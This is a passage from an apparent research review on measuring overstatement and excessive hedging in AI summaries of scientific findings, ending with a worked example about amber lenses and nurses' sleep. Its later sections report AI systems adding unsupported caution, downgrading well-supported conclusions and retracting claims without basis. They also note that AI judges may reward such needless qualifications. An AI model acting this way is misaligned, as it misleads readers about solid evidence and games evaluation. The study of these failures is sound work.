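The order is sensible, but the difference between 0.1 and 0.2 is smaller than the average error. The statements also differ in more than strength. The paper contains no formal proof, so the last statement is false, and any support check should catch it. Changing only "may" to "will" in a single sentence would be a harder test.

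James and colleagues also used the aspects defined by Pei and Jurgens to find which words mark overstated claims. Claims with higher scores contained more words expressing certainty, such as "will" and "guaranteed", and more words expressing completeness, such as "fully", "completely" and "exactly". They also contained more exact numbers. Words such as "show", "demonstrate" and "verify" became slightly less common as scores rose.

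These signs may not apply to AI answers. A machine-learning paper may exaggerate by attaching a precise number to a weak result, but an AI summary often does so by leaving the number out. For example, "Amber glasses improve sleep in shift workers" contains no number and none of the listed words, whereas the accurate answer includes "24 minutes".

### Counting hedges

Counting words takes much less computation than asking a model to judge each claim. *SciZoom* counted ten kinds of hedge, including "may", "could", "suggest" and "likely", in the abstracts of 44,946 papers from four machine-learning and language-processing conferences. The rate fell from 1.88 per 1,000 words before ChatGPT's release to 1.45 afterward, a drop of 22.8%. The rate of assertive words such as "demonstrate", "outperform" and "prove" hardly changed, from 9.29 to 9.25. Two of the conferences appear only in the later period,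 but hedging also fell at the other two, by 31.1% at NeurIPS and 20.7% at ICLR.

The abstracts averaged 177 words, so these rates amount to about one hedge in every three abstracts before ChatGPT and one in every four afterward. Most abstracts in both periods probably had none of the listed words. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about a particular abstract from the absence of a hedge, and even less about a particular claim. The evidence might have been strong enough that the claim didn't need a "may", or the authors might have expressed doubt in other words.

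Pei and Jurgens give an example of a sentence that expresses doubt without using any hedge from their list: "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship." In their data, the number of hedges had a correlation of only 0.55 with rated certainty, even though they had deliberately included many hedged sentences. When they trained a simple model on hedge words alone, its predictions on a random sample had almost no correlation with the ratings (−0.02).

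A hedged claim can still be unacceptable. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026) studied explanations that models wrote for data from personal sensors. An explanation that the data "may suggest stress" goes too far if the data contain no evidence of stress. Similarly, "Marlow and Tan may have chosen four weeks because of the body clock" is still an invented reason.

*SciZoom* suggests that language models are removing caution from abstracts. It argues that a change in research norms would have increased assertive words too. That argument is weak because authors can stop hedging without writing "demonstrate" more often. The assertive words it counted also include none of the terms for complete extent or certain probability that James and colleagues linked to overstatement. Hedging may also have begun to decline before language models were widely used. Thelwall cites a study of 2,652 articles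 in *Science* that found it falling between 1997 and 2021. Hedge counts can reveal a trend across thousands of papers, but finding its cause requires other evidence.

### When caution goes too far

If a test penalizes only overstatement, a model can get a perfect score by making every finding sound doubtful. *CalBrief* (Fu, Kang and Zhao, 2026) provides an example. Its benchmark, released in June, contains 16 sets of related papers, most of them about AI, and 96 conclusions that a reader might draw from a whole set. People labeled 61 of the conclusions "moderate", meaning the papers directly support them, and 35 "weak", meaning the support is partial, indirect or narrow.

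A narrow scope alone doesn't make a conclusion weak under the labeling rules. "Amber lenses lengthened sleep among nurses in these trials" can be moderate without any evidence about factory workers, because it is only about nurses. "Amber lenses lengthen sleep in shift workers" would be weak if the trials covered only nurses.

CalBrief is also the name of the system that Fu and colleagues tested. A language model extracts the evidence, and a fixed rule assigns each conclusion one of four labels: moderate, weak, uncertain or insufficient evidence. For example, the rule labels a conclusion uncertain if the papers lack outside validation relevant to it. The system downgraded 59 of the 61 conclusions that should have been labeled moderate, 21 of them all the way to "insufficient evidence". It never upgraded a weak conclusion to moderate, so a test that checked only for overstatement would find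 no errors. Only 3 of its 96 labels were correct, whereas labeling every conclusion "moderate" would have got 61 right.

To find the cause of this result, Fu and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash the same conclusions and changed one condition at a time. Asking the models to be careful did not cause it. The score is macro-F1, averaged here over "moderate" and "weak".

| Condition | Average score |
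|---|---|
| Choose between "moderate" and "weak" | 0.530 |
| Choose among four labels | 0.223 |
| Four labels, with notes on gaps and scope | 0.219 |
| Full CalBrief system, with its fixed rule | 0.041 |

Adding two labels accounted for 63% of the total drop and the fixed rule for most of the rest. But part of the drop from adding labels comes from the scoring, because the human labels included only "moderate" and "weak", so "uncertain" was always wrong, even when the evidence was thin. When the researchers counted both extra labels as "weak", Claude Sonnet's best score was 0.647, higher than the 0.555 it scored with two labels. GPT-4o and Gemini Flash did not improve in this way. Researchers who offer a judge an "uncertain" option therefore need to decide in advance how to score it.

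More direct evidence that instructions can make models too cautious comes from Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*. They asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that the text would hold up under peer review. Then they counted sentences that doubted or limited a claim without any basis in the paragraph:

rate of unsupported caution = 100 × number of such sentences / number of words

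In paragraphs analyzing results, the rate was 0.04 for the original authors, 0.08 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.30 for GPT-6 Astra. Across all paragraphs, Astra softened 38% of the authors' claims and retracted another 7.9%, writing that the original claim did not hold or had not been shown. Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted 0.4%.

The amount of unsupported caution Astra added depended heavily on the wording of the request. It added almost none when asked only to polish a paragraph. When asked to make the paragraph scientifically accurate, it added about 80% as much as when asked to prepare it for peer review. It added less when asked to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warranted, but still far more than when asked only to polish.

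Some of this caution was justified. Two PhD students checked Astra's revisions against the full papers and found that most of its retractions corrected claims or explanations that the authors had overstated. But most of the qualifications it added were redundant. AI reviewers gave higher scores to text with these qualifications, while people in a small study found it harder to read. An AI judge of overstatement might also score such text higher, which would reward a model for adding unnecessary qualifications.

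Many tests check mainly for overstatement. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) gives an AI judge six questions about certainty in summaries. Four cover only overstatement, such as a dropped "may" or a hypothesis presented as fact, and none asks specifically whether the summary makes a solid finding sound doubtful.

Counting overstatements and understatements separately is better than averaging them. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve certainty, the models still increased it in some cases and decreased it in others. An average would have hidden these errors because they roughly canceled out.

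Scoring accuracy together with restraint also helps show whether a model has merely become evasive. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) trained a model to investigate cases and leave them open when the evidence did not settle the cause. Overstated answers fell from 97% to 35%, while the share of answers naming the right cause rose only from 54% to 56%. The share that were both right and not overstated rose from 3% to 43%, so the training did more than make the model evasive. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the trained model's overstatement rate was 11% instead of 35%, but the ranking of the models stayed the same, so comparisons between models are safer than exact rates.

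### Three versions of one result

Marlow and Tan report in their abstract that nurses who wore amber lenses slept on average 24 minutes longer a day than those who wore clear ones. The table compares three paraphrases with that sentence. A positive number means the paraphrase is stronger than the original, a negative number means it is weaker, and 0 means about the same. For causal wording, the number is the change on the four-step scale, where the original is at step 1.

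| Paraphrase | Hedges | Certainty | Scope | Causal wording | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Amber lenses may improve sleep in shift workers." | 1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | Not given |
| B: "Nurses in the trial slept far longer with amber lenses than with clear ones." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| C: "Amber lenses made nurses in the trial sleep 24 minutes longer a day." | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 |

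Only A could mislead a factory worker into thinking the trial included people like them, yet it would look like the most careful version on a hedge count or a certainty score. B exaggerates only the size of the effect, which neither measure would detect.

Adding up the columns for certainty, scope, cause and size gives 1 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. A's hedge cancels out part of its overstatement. C looks worst, but it is the most accurate of the three if Marlow and Tan assigned the lenses at random, because their trial then supports causal wording. C's main fault is that it leaves out the confidence interval of 3 to 45 minutes.

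The scores also depend on which original sentence the claim is compared with. The abstract ends with the remark that amber lenses may help nurses who work at night. Compared with that remark, A is equally certain and no more causal, and its only fault is that it extends the claim from nurses to all shift workers.
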